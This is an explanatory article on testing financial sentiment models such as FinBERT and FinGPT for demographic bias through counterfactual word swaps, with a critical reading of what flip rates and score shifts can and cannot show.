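# Demographic bias in financial sentiment models, and whether sentiment shows how a model perceives people

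## What do sentiment models do in finance, and where do people enter the text?

Financial sentiment analysis automatically labels financial text as positive, negative or neutral. The text may be a news story, a company filing, the transcript of an investor call or a customer's letter. The wider field grew out of research on customer reviews around 2000, and its name now covers the automatic detection of almost any emotion or attitude in text (Mohammad, *Sentiment Analysis*, 2020). The aim in finance is usually narrower, and *FinBERT* (Araci, 2019) describes it as guessing how markets will react to the information in a text. A sentence with gloomy wording can therefore count as good news. One sentence in Araci's data reported a pre-tax loss of €0.3 million, against a loss of €2.2 million in an earlier quarter. The human annotators marked it positive, presumably because the loss had shrunk,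 but Araci's model marked it negative.

These models also process text about people and text that people write. A label might therefore depend on who the person is, and researchers have begun to test for that. Some treat a changed label as a sign of how the model perceives a group, such as women or disabled people. Whether that inference is sound depends largely on what the label is and how the model arrives at it.

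### From a sentence to a label

FinBERT, which Araci built in 2019 for a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, is a version of BERT, a general language model that learned English by filling in masked words. To score the sentence "The CEO said he was confident about next year's sales," FinBERT first splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a special marker at the front. Each token, including the marker, becomes a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then update each list using the others, so the numbers for "confident" come to depend on who is confident and about what. After the last layer, the marker's list represents the whole sentence. A small final layer turns that list into three raw scores, called logits, one for each label.

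A function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(label) = e^score(label) / (e^score(positive) + e^score(neutral) + e^score(negative))

Suppose the model scores the sentence 2.0 for positive, 1.0 for neutral and −1.0 for negative. Softmax converts these scores to about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%, and the model assigns the label with the highest percentage, "positive". The 70.5% measures how strongly the model favours that label over the other two, not how good the news is.

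Changing "he" to "she" replaces only one token, but because each layer mixes information between tokens, every list of numbers in the sentence can change a little. If the positive score falls to 1.6 and the neutral score rises to 1.4, the probabilities become roughly 53% positive, 43% neutral and 4% negative. The label is still "positive", though the probabilities have changed a lot. A slightly larger change in the scores would have made the label "neutral".

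FinBERT learned from two bodies of text. Its general knowledge of words came from BERT's training on more than 3.5 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, to which Araci added 46,143 Reuters documents. It learned to label sentiment from a much smaller source, the Financial PhraseBank, which contains 4,845 sentences from financial news. Sixteen people with a background in finance or business had labelled these sentences by the likely effect on the company's share price. Araci trained on 3,101 of them. FinBERT's labels matched the annotators' on 86% of all sentences, and on 97% of those where the annotators had been unanimous. If FinBERT does treat "he" and "she" differently, the cause could lie in either body of text, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

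### Asking a generative model for the same label

A large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots, predicts the next token and has no final layer with three outputs, so the user has to pose the task as a question. *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026) did this with FinMA and FinGPT, two finance models with 7 billion parameters each. The prompt asked for the sentiment of a statement from a financial news article, listed the three permitted answers, quoted the statement and ended with "Answer:".

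Without constraints, a model may begin its reply with a stray space or something irrelevant, so the researchers blocked every token that could not begin one of the three labels. Because "positive" and "Positive" are different tokens with different scores, they combined the variants of each label with the formula log(Σ e^score), which pools their probabilities, and then applied softmax across the three totals. The model always output its most probable token, so the same prompt produced the same answer each time. The result, like FinBERT's, is three probabilities and a label.

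Other prompts specify a numerical score. One in *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) uses a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 5 (highly positive). In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had twelve LLMs score 3,575 company filings from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish). The prompt called for a neutral reading of the evidence, but adding a role, such as short seller or risk manager, moved the score by 0.20 on average across the four main roles. Part of the shift arose because the role also affected which passages the model received, but 69% of it remained when the passages were identical. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in nine OpenAI models, whose evaluations of the same financial data changed with positive or negative framing. Any sentiment finding from a prompted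 model therefore reflects both the model and the prompt. FinBERT takes no instructions, so it does not have this source of variation.

### Which models do the work now

FinBERT is seven years old, which is old for this field, but people still use it. Its page from Prosus, the consumer internet group that publishes it, showed about 1.6 million downloads in a month in mid-2026, though the number of users is surely far smaller because automated systems can download a model repeatedly. Three generations of methods now coexist. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) compares twelve models from all three on the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences with unanimous labels.

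The oldest method counts words from lists of positive and negative terms, and it matched the annotators on only 54% to 64% of sentences. Finance-specific models like FinBERT scored 92% to 99.9%. General-purpose open LLMs, which weren't trained for the task, ranged from 73% for the smallest, Gemma 3, to 92% for Qwen 2.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Bisharat and Hean tested separately, scored 93.6%.

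The ranking overstates the advantage of finance-specific models, because FinBERT, which scored 97%, and the models at the very top were trained on data from the same benchmark. FinBERT-Tone, a finance-specific model without that advantage, scored 91.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from Qwen 2.5's score. The open LLMs in the comparison were also small, at 1 to 7 billion parameters. A firm choosing a tool today could reasonably pick either a small classifier, which is cheap and needs no prompt, or a general LLM it already uses for other work.

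### What the labels are for

Araci's thesis ends with the remark that financial sentiment analysis is only as useful as the decisions it can support. The best-documented of those decisions concern securities. In 2024 surveys reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, 43% of 30 regulators and self-regulatory bodies named sentiment analysis as a current or near-term use of AI by firms in their markets. Among 184 industry respondents, 16% reported it for their own organisation.

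In trading, a sentiment score is one of many inputs to models that forecast prices or pick stocks. Fortune (2025) described a move from word lists to LLMs, since an LLM can recognise that "growth slowed less than expected" is good news. Studies disagree on how well such signals work. *Not All News Is Equal*, a 2026 paper on aluminium prices, cites a study of 417 large US stocks in which a fine-tuned LLM produced higher returns than FinBERT or word lists. Bisharat and Hean studied 221 earnings announcements from 15 large US firms and found that several models' scores rose with earnings surprises, but no model's score was significantly associated with the next day's share return. Fifteen heavily watched companies are a narrow sample, but the result suggests that a model can agree closely with annotators and still be of little use for predicting the outcome its user cares about.

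Risk monitoring tracks the same scores over time. The data company LSEG sells sentiment measures from earnings-call transcripts and suggests that clients watch for changes in how companies talk about particular topics. The market-intelligence firm AlphaSense (2026) turns the scores of individual transcripts into indices of executive and analyst language, which it offers as early signals of confidence and risk.

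Earnings calls are long, so firms also want summaries of them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) list summarizing these calls among the current uses of LLMs, and warn that summaries can make neutral or negative text sound more positive. Economists analyze the calls in bulk. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) used sentiment data from them to gauge US companies' optimism about AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* applied the same technique with different labels, using a small open LLM to tag some 911,000 sentences by whether the firm described its productivity as rising, falling or unchanged.

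There is less evidence about complaints and insurance claims. IOSCO describes chatbots that classify and route clients' queries, and cites industry reports of LLMs that summarise potential complaints from call centres. It also cites an OECD survey in which financial regulators reported that AI is used in claims processing. None of this shows that firms use sentiment scores to decide whose complaint or claim to handle first. That use is plausible, and a tone score would be easy to add to such systems, but its extent is unknown.

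### Text about a person and text by a person

The sentence about the shrinking pre-tax loss mentions no one, but the CEO sentence involves at least three people: the executive, the reporter who wrote it and the investor who reads it. Mohammad distinguishes the sentiment of the writer, of the reader and of anyone the text mentions, and notes that most research studies the writer's. These can easily differ. A newsreader who reports a refugee crisis describes a terrible event but may not express any feeling about it, and a reporter who writes that a CEO is confident may privately think the CEO is wrong. FinBERT returns one label for the whole sentence and doesn't indicate whose attitude the label reflects.

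People enter financial text in both positions, as subject and as author:

| Person | Text about the person | Text by the person |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | News story on the CEO's forecast | The CEO's answers on an earnings call |
| Borrower | Loan officer's note on the applicant | Applicant's letter explaining a missed payment |
| Customer | Call-centre agent's summary | The complaint itself |
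| Insurance claimant | Adjuster's report | Claimant's account of the accident |

Of the people who appear in financial text, executives attract the most commercial activity. LSEG illustrates its transcript product with a CEO who talks about supply chains, inflation and a marketing campaign, and offers to measure the CEO's tone on each topic.

In text about a person, the demographic cue is usually an explicit word or phrase, such as a pronoun, a name, a nationality or a mention of disability. The model has learned associations with these words, which may raise or lower the score. Text written by a person can carry demographic cues without such words, because people differ in dialect, first language and how bluntly they complain. A classifier that learned tone from business news may therefore score two accounts of the same loss differently. Mohammad points out that the emotions people attach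 to the same events can also vary significantly between cultures.

Changing "he" to "she" tests for the first kind of bias but not the second. Testing for the second requires the same content written in different voices, which is harder because rewriting a text usually changes other things too. An accurate label can also do harm. If a bank answered its most negative complaints first, a courteous customer would wait longer than an angry one with the same grievance, even though the model had labeled both letters correctly.

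### The vocabulary of testing

Gender is a protected attribute, a characteristic that should not change how an institution treats a person. "The CEO said he was confident" and "The CEO said she was confident" form a counterfactual pair, two texts meant to differ only in a demographic cue. Hadj Kacem and colleagues used such pairs in an audit, a systematic test of a model's behaviour. They made 125,161 pairs from 16,969 real financial sentences by varying gender, race and descriptions of the body. They then ran the pairs through five models and measured the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two texts received different labels.

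In finance, "bias" often has nothing to do with demographics. The five biases that Kong and colleagues discuss include look-ahead bias, where a test of a trading strategy uses information from after the trade, and survivorship bias, where the test leaves out companies that failed. The role experiment by Asaad and colleagues is also a bias audit, but it involves no protected attribute.

A proxy is something researchers measure in place of what they want to know. Hadj Kacem and colleagues describe sentiment analysis as their "proxy to study bias in financial language models", partly because two labels are easier to compare than two passages of free text. Their stated concern is about decisions in investment, lending and recruitment, but their experiment did not ask the models to make any such decisions.

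## Why is a sentiment label taken to show how a model perceives an input?

An auditor who suspects that a lender's language model disadvantages women could test the lending decision directly, but that requires realistic applications, the lender's instructions to the model and, ideally, repayment records. Much of the appeal of a sentiment test is that it's easier to run, since it requires only some sentences and a list of words to swap.

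Labels are also easier to compare than free text. A program can count changed labels across any number of counterfactual pairs. Two letters from a chatbot nearly always differ somewhere, so someone has to decide which differences matter. The auditor also doesn't need to know the correct label. If changing "he" to "she" shouldn't change the label, any change counts against the model, and Hadj Kacem and colleagues applied that rule to their five financial models. Many of the classifiers are free to download and small enough to run on a laptop.

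Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, also give a methodological reason. Questionnaire answers are easy to count, but they are usually short, and the forced choices look little like ordinary use of a model. Essays are closer to ordinary use but hard to score. They call sentiment classification a "practical middle ground" because people do use models for it and it still yields a label. They put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models, in six languages, for the sentiment towards the politician, which gave nearly 25 million labels. For each sentence they computed the entropy of the labels, which is zero if every name gets the same label and rises as the labels spread out. It was above zero for every combination of model and language, and the models tended to rate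 left-wing and centrist politicians more favourably than right-wing ones. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, scaled the method up to 1.9 billion data points with sixteen models.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Researchers were running such tests on sentiment models years before today's chatbots. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 systems. Their test set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, contains 8,640 English sentences built from eleven templates. Seven templates have slots for a person and an emotion word, as in "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]." The other four have a slot only for the person, as in "I saw [person] in the market." There are 60 options for the person: twenty phrases, such as "my daughter" and "my son",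 and forty first names, half common among African Americans and half among European Americans. Each of the seven longer templates also takes twenty emotion words, so it yields 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences, while each of the other four yields 60.

The systems came from fifty teams in a public competition to measure emotion in tweets. Each system gave a score from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive the feeling is). The teams ran their systems on the corpus without knowing what it was for. Kiritchenko and Mohammad then compared the scores for matched sentences, such as one with "my mom" and one with "my dad", and tested whether each system consistently scored one group higher.

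Depending on the emotion, 75% to 86% of systems consistently gave one gender higher scores, and 76% to 92% consistently gave one race higher scores. On valence, 29 of 36 systems rated sentences with European American names as more positive, while 4 did the reverse. Sentences about women were rated as more positive by 22 systems, and sentences about men by 9. The differences were small. Among systems with a significant difference, the average gap was at most 0.03, though the largest gap for a single pair was 0.34.

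The systems that passed weren't necessarily more consistent. On anger, scores within a pair differed by about 0.04 on average for systems without a significant gender difference, and by less than 0.02 for systems with one. The passing systems' larger differences went in both directions, so they cancelled out. An auditor who counted changed labels would probably have ranked the systems in the opposite order.

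The competition asked for the intensity that "best represents the mental state of the tweeter", so a higher anger score for "The conversation with Latisha was irritating" is an estimate that the speaker is angrier, which is different from a low opinion of Latisha. Kiritchenko and Mohammad noted that the gaps matched some common stereotypes, and left their effect on real applications for further research. As an example of how a gap might matter, they described a customer-support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's.

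*No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) applies the same corpus to newer models, and the direction of the gender gap varies between them. For sentences with the word "angry", a model with 1.1 billion parameters gave a higher average intensity for men (49, against 41.5 for women), while one with 8 billion gave a higher average for women (36, against 30 for men). The models' answers were partly random, so some of both gaps may be noise.

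### Scoring what the model writes

Chatbots usually produce free text, and auditors soon ran sentiment classifiers on that too. This test is different because the audited model and the classifier are separate systems. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write a thousand continuations of "My friend is a baker, and we" and a thousand of the same sentence about an accountant. Google's commercial sentiment classifier scored the baker continuations as more positive.

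To measure by how much, the team compared the whole distributions of scores. For any cut-off t between 0 and 1, take the share of baker texts that score above t and the share of accountant texts that do, and note the gap between the shares. The average gap over all cut-offs is called the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W₁ = average over t of |P(baker score > t) − P(accountant score > t)|

Here it was 0.13, so the two shares differed by 13 percentage points on average.

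The classifier may itself be biased. If the word "accountant" affects its score, it will score two texts differently even when they are otherwise identical. Huang and colleagues therefore added two more classifiers, one of which only counts positive and negative opinion words. It is less accurate (about 70% on a standard test, against 93% for their BERT-based classifier), but naming an occupation can't affect its score. On 100 sentences, the three classifiers' scores had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.79 with human ratings, which is decent evidence that the scores track tone. But tone may not reflect an attitude towards accountants, since stories about accountants may just contain more tax bills.

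Developers of large models adopted the approach for their own systems, and it remains common. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) scores completions with VADER, a 2014 tool that combines a word list with rules about context. It also measures toxicity and regard, the attitude a text expresses towards a group. VADER is also one of the tools in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026), whose title states its finding. A difference in scores between texts in a man's voice and texts in a woman's could therefore come from the classifier alone.

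The evidence from such a test can be thin, as in a recent audit of career advice. For *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put 30 requests to Llama 3.1 70B and an early-2024 version of GPT-4, both now old models. Each request opened with one of eight identities, such as a younger male immigrant professional, and VADER scored the sentiment of the replies. GPT-4 showed no statistically significant sentiment gaps. Llama's replies to older immigrant women scored 0.20 lower than its replies to younger immigrant men, on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.047). But eight identities make 28 pairs, so chance alone would produce one or two significant results per model. The team did not correct for this and calls the work exploratory. GPT-4's replies differed most in their use of hedging words such as "might", which a sentiment score isn't designed to measure.

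An LLM's tone can also differ between groups when the LLM has no effect on the decision. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied letters explaining refusals, such as a denial of credit. A separate statistical model without access to the protected attributes had already made every decision, and five LLMs only wrote the explanations. When the prompt disclosed a protected attribute, the LLMs gave less explanation or a more negative one to groups that have faced discrimination or that stereotypes link with worse outcomes. Withholding the attribute removed most of those gaps. A colder letter may well harm the person who receives it, but its tone is not evidence of who got credit.

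### Asking the model for its attitude

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) uses the most direct method, which is to ask the model. It borrows the self-report questionnaire from social psychology and has models rate their attitudes towards named groups on a numerical scale. This method doesn't use a sentiment classifier, but a reader may easily describe its results in the same way as a classifier's, by saying that the model is "more negative" about one group.

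*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested models on Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that arose among young people of many ethnic backgrounds. Models with more stereotyped word associations also gave more stereotyped ratings, which is evidence that their answers aren't arbitrary. The rank correlation was 0.67 when the association test named the groups. It was weaker when the test didn't name them, so part of the agreement may come from the similarity of the two tests.

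A larger problem is that developers train chatbots in how to talk about groups. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked people and eleven LLMs to rate the same short descriptions of job applicants, workers, prospective tenants and immigrants. Instruction-tuned models tended to favour marginalised groups, but negative biases persisted in tests where the groups were less explicit. The researchers suspect that naming a group triggers socially desirable answers that the models learned in training. If so, a warm self-rating may reflect only that training, which makes it weak evidence of how the model perceives the group.

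### What "perception" could mean

Someone could report the result of any of these tests as "the model perceives women differently". That sentence has at least three meanings.

Encoding means the model's internal states register a person's group. A model needs some encoding to choose the right pronoun later in a paragraph. Association means the model links the group with good or bad qualities when probed, for example older people with slowness. Treatment means the model decides differently about otherwise identical people. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested treatment directly in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent five models 40,726 requests for decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

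A model can encode gender without linking either gender to anything bad, and it can make such links without applying them to a loan.

| Test | Encoding | Association | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model labels a text | Only indirectly, through a change in the output | Possibly, if the label concerns the person | Only where the label feeds a decision |
| A second classifier scores text the model wrote | Only indirectly, and the classifier adds its own errors | Possibly, if the text is about the group | Not the decision, though a colder reply can do harm |
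| The tested model states its attitude | Shows little beyond recognition of the group's name | The stated attitude, which training may have shaped | No |

Some researchers infer what a model encodes from its labels alone. Elbouanani and colleagues, for example, argued in 2025 that LLMs "have an internal representation of entities", partly because politicians with similar politics received similar labels. A changed label is evidence of this only in a weak sense: if changing one word changes the output, something inside the model must have changed too. But FinBERT's internal numbers also change when "Monday" replaces "Tuesday". To show that a model registers gender, and doesn't merely react to particular words, a researcher would have to look inside it for a pattern that "she", "Mrs" and women's names share. An unchanged label doesn't show that the pattern is absent.

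### From a changed label to a biased decision

The full inference, from a swapped word to an unfair loan, has four steps:

1. The label changed. For this to count, it has to happen again on a second run. FinBERT gives the same output for the same sentence every time, but a chatbot that picks its words partly at random may not, so the auditor has to repeat the test or switch the randomness off.
2. The demographic word caused the change. The two texts have to match in everything else, including what they imply. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu left out sentences such as those about "US President Donald Trump", because another name could make them misleading. Demographic swaps also have to change labels more often than placebo swaps, which replace a word with no demographic meaning.
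3. The change shows a different view of the group. Both texts have to deserve the same label, and the label has to concern the person, as opposed to the event, the share price or the speaker's mood. The changes also have to lean the same way across many sentences.
4. That view would alter a decision. The model has to draw on the same association when it reads an application full of incomes and debts, or else the lender has to use the sentiment score itself.

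Each step depends on the ones before it, so doubt about any step carries over to the conclusion. An auditor who is 80% confident in each of the four steps, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be about 41% confident in the conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

A careful experiment can show that a word changed a label, but it is harder to infer from this how the model views a group, because that depends on what the sentences mean. Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) made this point about the Equity Evaluation Corpus in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*. Some of the corpus's sentences test a stereotype, such as the "Angry Black Woman", while others test whether a system allows members of a group the full range of human emotions, and a single average score can't separate the two.

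In their audit of 1.9 billion data points, Elbouanani and colleagues address part of the problem by writing sentences whose wording alone determines the label. In one, a country publishes an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for proof. The country isn't credible in that sentence, whether it is Sweden or Algeria, so a label that depends on the name is a mistake. Even then, the researchers describe their scores as showing "representational tendencies", a claim about association that leaves the question of treatment open. Real financial sentences seldom determine the label so clearly.

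Whether a model's sentiment labels bear on decisions also depends on the kind of model. FinBERT can't make loan decisions, so the way it represents borrowers matters only if someone uses its scores to make a decision. A general LLM can use the same network to label a sentence and to assess a loan application, so a link between a group and bad news could plausibly affect either task. However, the application contains far more information to outweigh that link.

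### The case for the proxy

The best argument for sentiment tests is that a label that depends on an irrelevant "she" is an error in any product that uses sentiment scores, whether or not the label shows how the model perceives women. If a firm sorts complaints by tone, for example, the error can delay someone's complaint whatever the model associates with women, so the firm should test the scores themselves.

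Results from artificial sentences can also carry over to real ones. For Llama 3 70B, Elbouanani and colleagues found that the biases they measured with artificial sentences correlated at 0.88 to 0.98 with those they measured with real ones, across politicians, parties, companies and news sources. This answers the common complaint that template sentences are too artificial to reveal anything, at least for labelling tasks like these. None of the comparisons involved loans, so the finding doesn't extend to them.

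For models that do make decisions, the strongest claim is that sentiment works as a quick first screen. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) defends a similar screen for chatbots that answer library patrons' questions. It trains simple classifiers to predict a patron's group from the chatbot's reply. If they do better than chance, a further analysis looks for the words that revealed the group. The paper describes this screen as necessary but "not a sufficient test of equitable service". For sentiment, even "necessary" is too strong, since a model could refuse more loans to one group while labelling every sentence about that group correctly. A flagged pair is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but the absence of flagged pairs doesn't show that the model's decisions are fair.

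## How do auditors test financial sentiment models for demographic bias, and what have they found?

To audit a sentiment model, auditors need pairs of texts, a way to read the model's labels and a rule for what counts as bias. They can build the pairs from templates, as in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, or change words in real text. Hadj Kacem and colleagues changed real text in their March 2026 audit, which they describe as the first comprehensive study of bias detection in financial language models. They also wanted to make audits cheaper, because a firm would have to repeat the audit each time it retrained a model.

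### Making the pairs

The text came from the US part of FinSen, a public dataset of financial news articles, headlines and company statements covering 15 years. Its 16,969 "sentences" run from 42 to 186 words, which makes many of them short paragraphs. Changing one word usually affects a passage that long less than it affects a six-word template, so the flip rates below aren't comparable with results from templates.

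To change the words, the team used HInter, a testing tool that Papadakis and other researchers released in 2025. HInter looks for words that appear in a dictionary of demographic terms and replaces them. The dictionary covers three attributes:

- **Gender:** pronouns ("he" and "she"), nouns ("businessman" and "businesswoman") and jobs with a stereotyped gender ("CEO" and "Assistant").
- **Race:** racial terms ("Black" and "White"), but also nationalities ("American" and "Chinese").
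- **Body:** descriptions of someone's body or a disability, as when "man" becomes "autistic man".

HInter also compares the grammatical structure of the two versions to discard swaps that garble the sentence. This check can't detect changes in meaning. For example, replacing "CEO" with "assistant" keeps the sentence grammatical but changes the news it reports.

In a sentence such as "He leads the American firm to success", the tool can swap the pronoun, the nationality or both. Swapping both is meant to find intersectional bias, which affects people who belong to two groups at once, such as Black women. Audits that test one attribute at a time may miss it. In this example, though, the new sentence describes a woman who leads an Asian firm. She may not be Asian, so the pair doesn't test how the model treats Asian women.

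The study reports 125,161 pairs in total, with 121,490 for race, 105,962 for gender and 22,972 for body. These three counts add up to 250,424, about twice the total, so nearly every pair must count under two attributes. Most likely, each of the 125,161 cases consists of a double swap and its two component single swaps. About 82% of the cases would then combine gender with race. Most of the "race" swaps are probably swaps of nationality, since financial news mentions American and Chinese companies far more often than anyone's race.

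### Reading the labels

Three of the five models are classifiers: FinBERT and the newer DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa. The other two, FinMA and FinGPT, generate text, so Hadj Kacem and colleagues had to derive labels from the models' scores for the permitted answers, combining spellings such as "positive" and "Positive".

Pooling the scores for different spellings of a label can matter when a model is nearly undecided. Suppose FinMA gives "neutral" a score of 2.1, "positive" 2.0 and "Positive" 1.9. The model outputs "neutral", the highest-scoring token. But the two spellings of positive have a pooled score of log(e^2.0 + e^1.9), or about 2.64, so the probabilities favour positive. Now suppose a swap raises "positive" to 2.2 and lowers "Positive" to 1.6. The model outputs "positive", yet the pooled score is still about 2.64. An auditor who takes the label from the output word would record a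 flip, although the swap only changed how the score was split between the two spellings.

The researchers count any change of label as bias. Software testers call this kind of rule metamorphic because it compares two outputs with each other without checking whether either is correct. With single gender swaps, FinBERT's label changed in 0.69% of pairs, or about 730 of 105,962.

The rule counts a change from positive to negative the same as a change from positive to neutral, and it ignores the direction of the change. The flip rates would therefore be the same whether every change hurt women or the changes hurt men and women equally. The study does not report whether the versions about women got worse labels than those about men.

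### How often the labels changed

The table gives the flip rates in percent, with the single-swap rate before the double-swap rate in each cell. The last row gives the share of double-swap flips in which neither single swap changed the label.

| Swap | FinBERT | DeBERTa-v3 | DistilRoBERTa | FinMA | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 2.77 / 2.25 | 6.10 / 6.55 |
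| Race | 0.25 / 0.41 | 0.30 / 0.46 | 0.30 / 0.46 | 3.25 / 3.29 | 6.13 / 6.07 |
| Body | 1.89 / 1.88 | 1.69 / 1.67 | 1.69 / 1.67 | 9.23 / 7.48 | 5.39 / 2.77 |
| All | 0.58 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.75 | 3.99 / 3.23 | 6.05 / 5.97 |
| Missed by single swaps | 30.34 | 29.95 | 29.95 | 4.05 | 31.29 |

The overall rates are averages of the three attribute rates, weighted by the number of pairs, except for FinMA's single-swap rate. The paper reports that rate as 3.99%, but the same calculation gives 3.6%. The difference is too small to change the overall pattern, in which the classifiers changed fewer than 1% of labels and the generative models changed between 3% and 6%.

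Body swaps had the highest flip rate in every model except FinGPT. Part of the reason may be that swaps like "man" to "autistic man" add a word and new information, whereas "he" to "she" only replaces a word. FinGPT's single-swap rates are nearly the same for all three attributes, at 5% to 6%, which would be expected if the model were generally unstable and almost any edit could change its label. The study has no placebo swaps that could confirm this.

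The classifiers' results have the same gap. Giskard, a maker of AI-testing tools, ran an automated scan of the same DistilRoBERTa model, *Report for mrm8488/distilroberta-finetuned-financial-news-sentiment-analysis*, in which typos changed 9.5% of labels and capital letters changed 32.2%. These figures show that the model's labels can change for reasons unrelated to people, but they are not a baseline for the 0.60%, because several typos at once disturb a text much more than one swapped pronoun.

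Hadj Kacem and colleagues prefer small classifiers to large generative models because the classifiers have lower flip rates. The evidence does not fully support this preference. A model that labelled every text neutral would have a flip rate of zero and be useless. Milder forms of this problem are common, since a classifier that gives its top label a probability of 0.99 will seldom flip, whatever it has learned about women. The two groups of models also differ in size, training and whether they need a prompt, and any of these could explain the gap.

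The study also can't show whether financial training makes bias worse, because all five models have had it. *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, by Zhou, Ni and colleagues, compared finance-specific LLMs with others and found stronger "financial bias" in the specialised ones. But its subject is the irrational tendencies of investors, which may have a different cause from flips after demographic swaps. FinMA and FinGPT both build on Llama 2, a model from 2023, so their rates are a poor guide to what a firm would find in a current LLM.

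The number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each FinSen text produced about seven pairs on average, and several pairs from the same text may flip together if the model is nearly undecided about that text. FinBERT's 730 gender flips could therefore come from 700 texts or from 100. The paper counts only pairs, and a count of the affected texts would also be useful.

### What single swaps miss

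About 30% of the classifiers' double-swap flips were hidden, meaning that neither swap alone changed the label. Double swaps rarely changed the label, so hidden flips were a small share of all cases: 0.23% for FinBERT (30.34% of the 0.75% that flipped, or about 280 of 125,161 cases), 1.9% for FinGPT and 0.13% for FinMA.

A hidden flip can also occur without any special reaction to the combination of groups. Suppose a text scores 48% for positive and 44% for neutral, and each swap moves 1.5 percentage points from positive to neutral. After one swap the scores are 46.5% and 45.5%, so the label stays positive. After both they are 45% and 47%, so the label becomes neutral even though the two effects simply add up. To find a genuinely intersectional effect, an auditor would have to check whether the shift from the double swap differs from the sum of the two single shifts, which requires the probabilities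 rather than a count of flips.

The second swap can also cancel the first. In FinGPT, body swaps alone changed 5.39% of labels, or about 1,240, but body swaps combined with another swap changed only 2.77%, or about 640. If the cases have the structure suggested above, the second swap restored the original label in at least 600 of them. It's hard to read this as bias against any particular group, because a model whose labels are unstable under small edits would behave in much the same way.

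### Do the models flip on the same texts?

Hadj Kacem and colleagues report that the three classifiers share over 94% of their flips, and they conclude that auditors could reuse inputs between such models. An auditor could then find the pairs that flip using a model that takes little compute to run, and reuse them on one that takes more.

Two columns of the table cast doubt on that result. All nine of DeBERTa-v3's figures are identical to DistilRoBERTa's, and the paper says the two models also flipped on exactly the same pairs. They should be different networks. Manuel Romero released both under the name mrm8488, and his page for *deberta-v3-ft-financial-news-sentiment-analysis* lists its own tokenizer and a 568-megabyte weights file. DistilRoBERTa's roughly 82 million parameters would take up about 330 megabytes at the usual four bytes each.

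Flips happen mostly where a model is close to undecided, and two separately trained networks will rarely be undecided about the same texts. They are very unlikely to agree on all of about 740 gender flips, and on all the other flips too. A processing mistake is far more likely. The analysis may have read one file of outputs twice, or loaded one model under both names. The paper presents the full overlap as a finding and doesn't explain it. Its code is public, so anyone with a suitable computer could check this by running both models on the same pairs.

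If the two columns do come from one set of outputs, the evidence that classifiers share flips rests on one comparison instead of three, between FinBERT and a single other model. That comparison would also need checking, because a 94% overlap is surprisingly high for two networks with different training, and FinBERT also matches the other two to two decimal places in a separate analysis of score shifts. The flip rates of FinMA and FinGPT would not be affected, and neither would FinBERT's unless its outputs have the same problem.

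The generative models have the opposite pattern. FinMA and FinGPT are the same size and have the same ancestor, yet they share only nine flips. If their flips were unrelated, the double-swap rates in the table would give about 240 shared pairs (3.23% × 5.97% × 125,161). So the two models seem to overlap less than they would by chance, unless the nine come from a smaller set of pairs. Financial language models do not have in common whatever makes FinMA change its label.

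### Measuring score shifts

A flip rate records only whether the label changed. The score shift, which is the change in the label probabilities within a pair, also captures movements that leave the label alone. Hadj Kacem and colleagues measured it mainly with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If the original text has the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the changed text has q₁, q₂ and q₃, the first step is to average them:

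mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

The distance depends on how far each set of probabilities lies from that average:

distance = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0, when the model gives both texts identical probabilities, to 1, when no label has a nonzero probability for both texts.

Two invented pairs illustrate how the distance and the label can disagree. The probabilities are for negative, neutral and positive, in that order.

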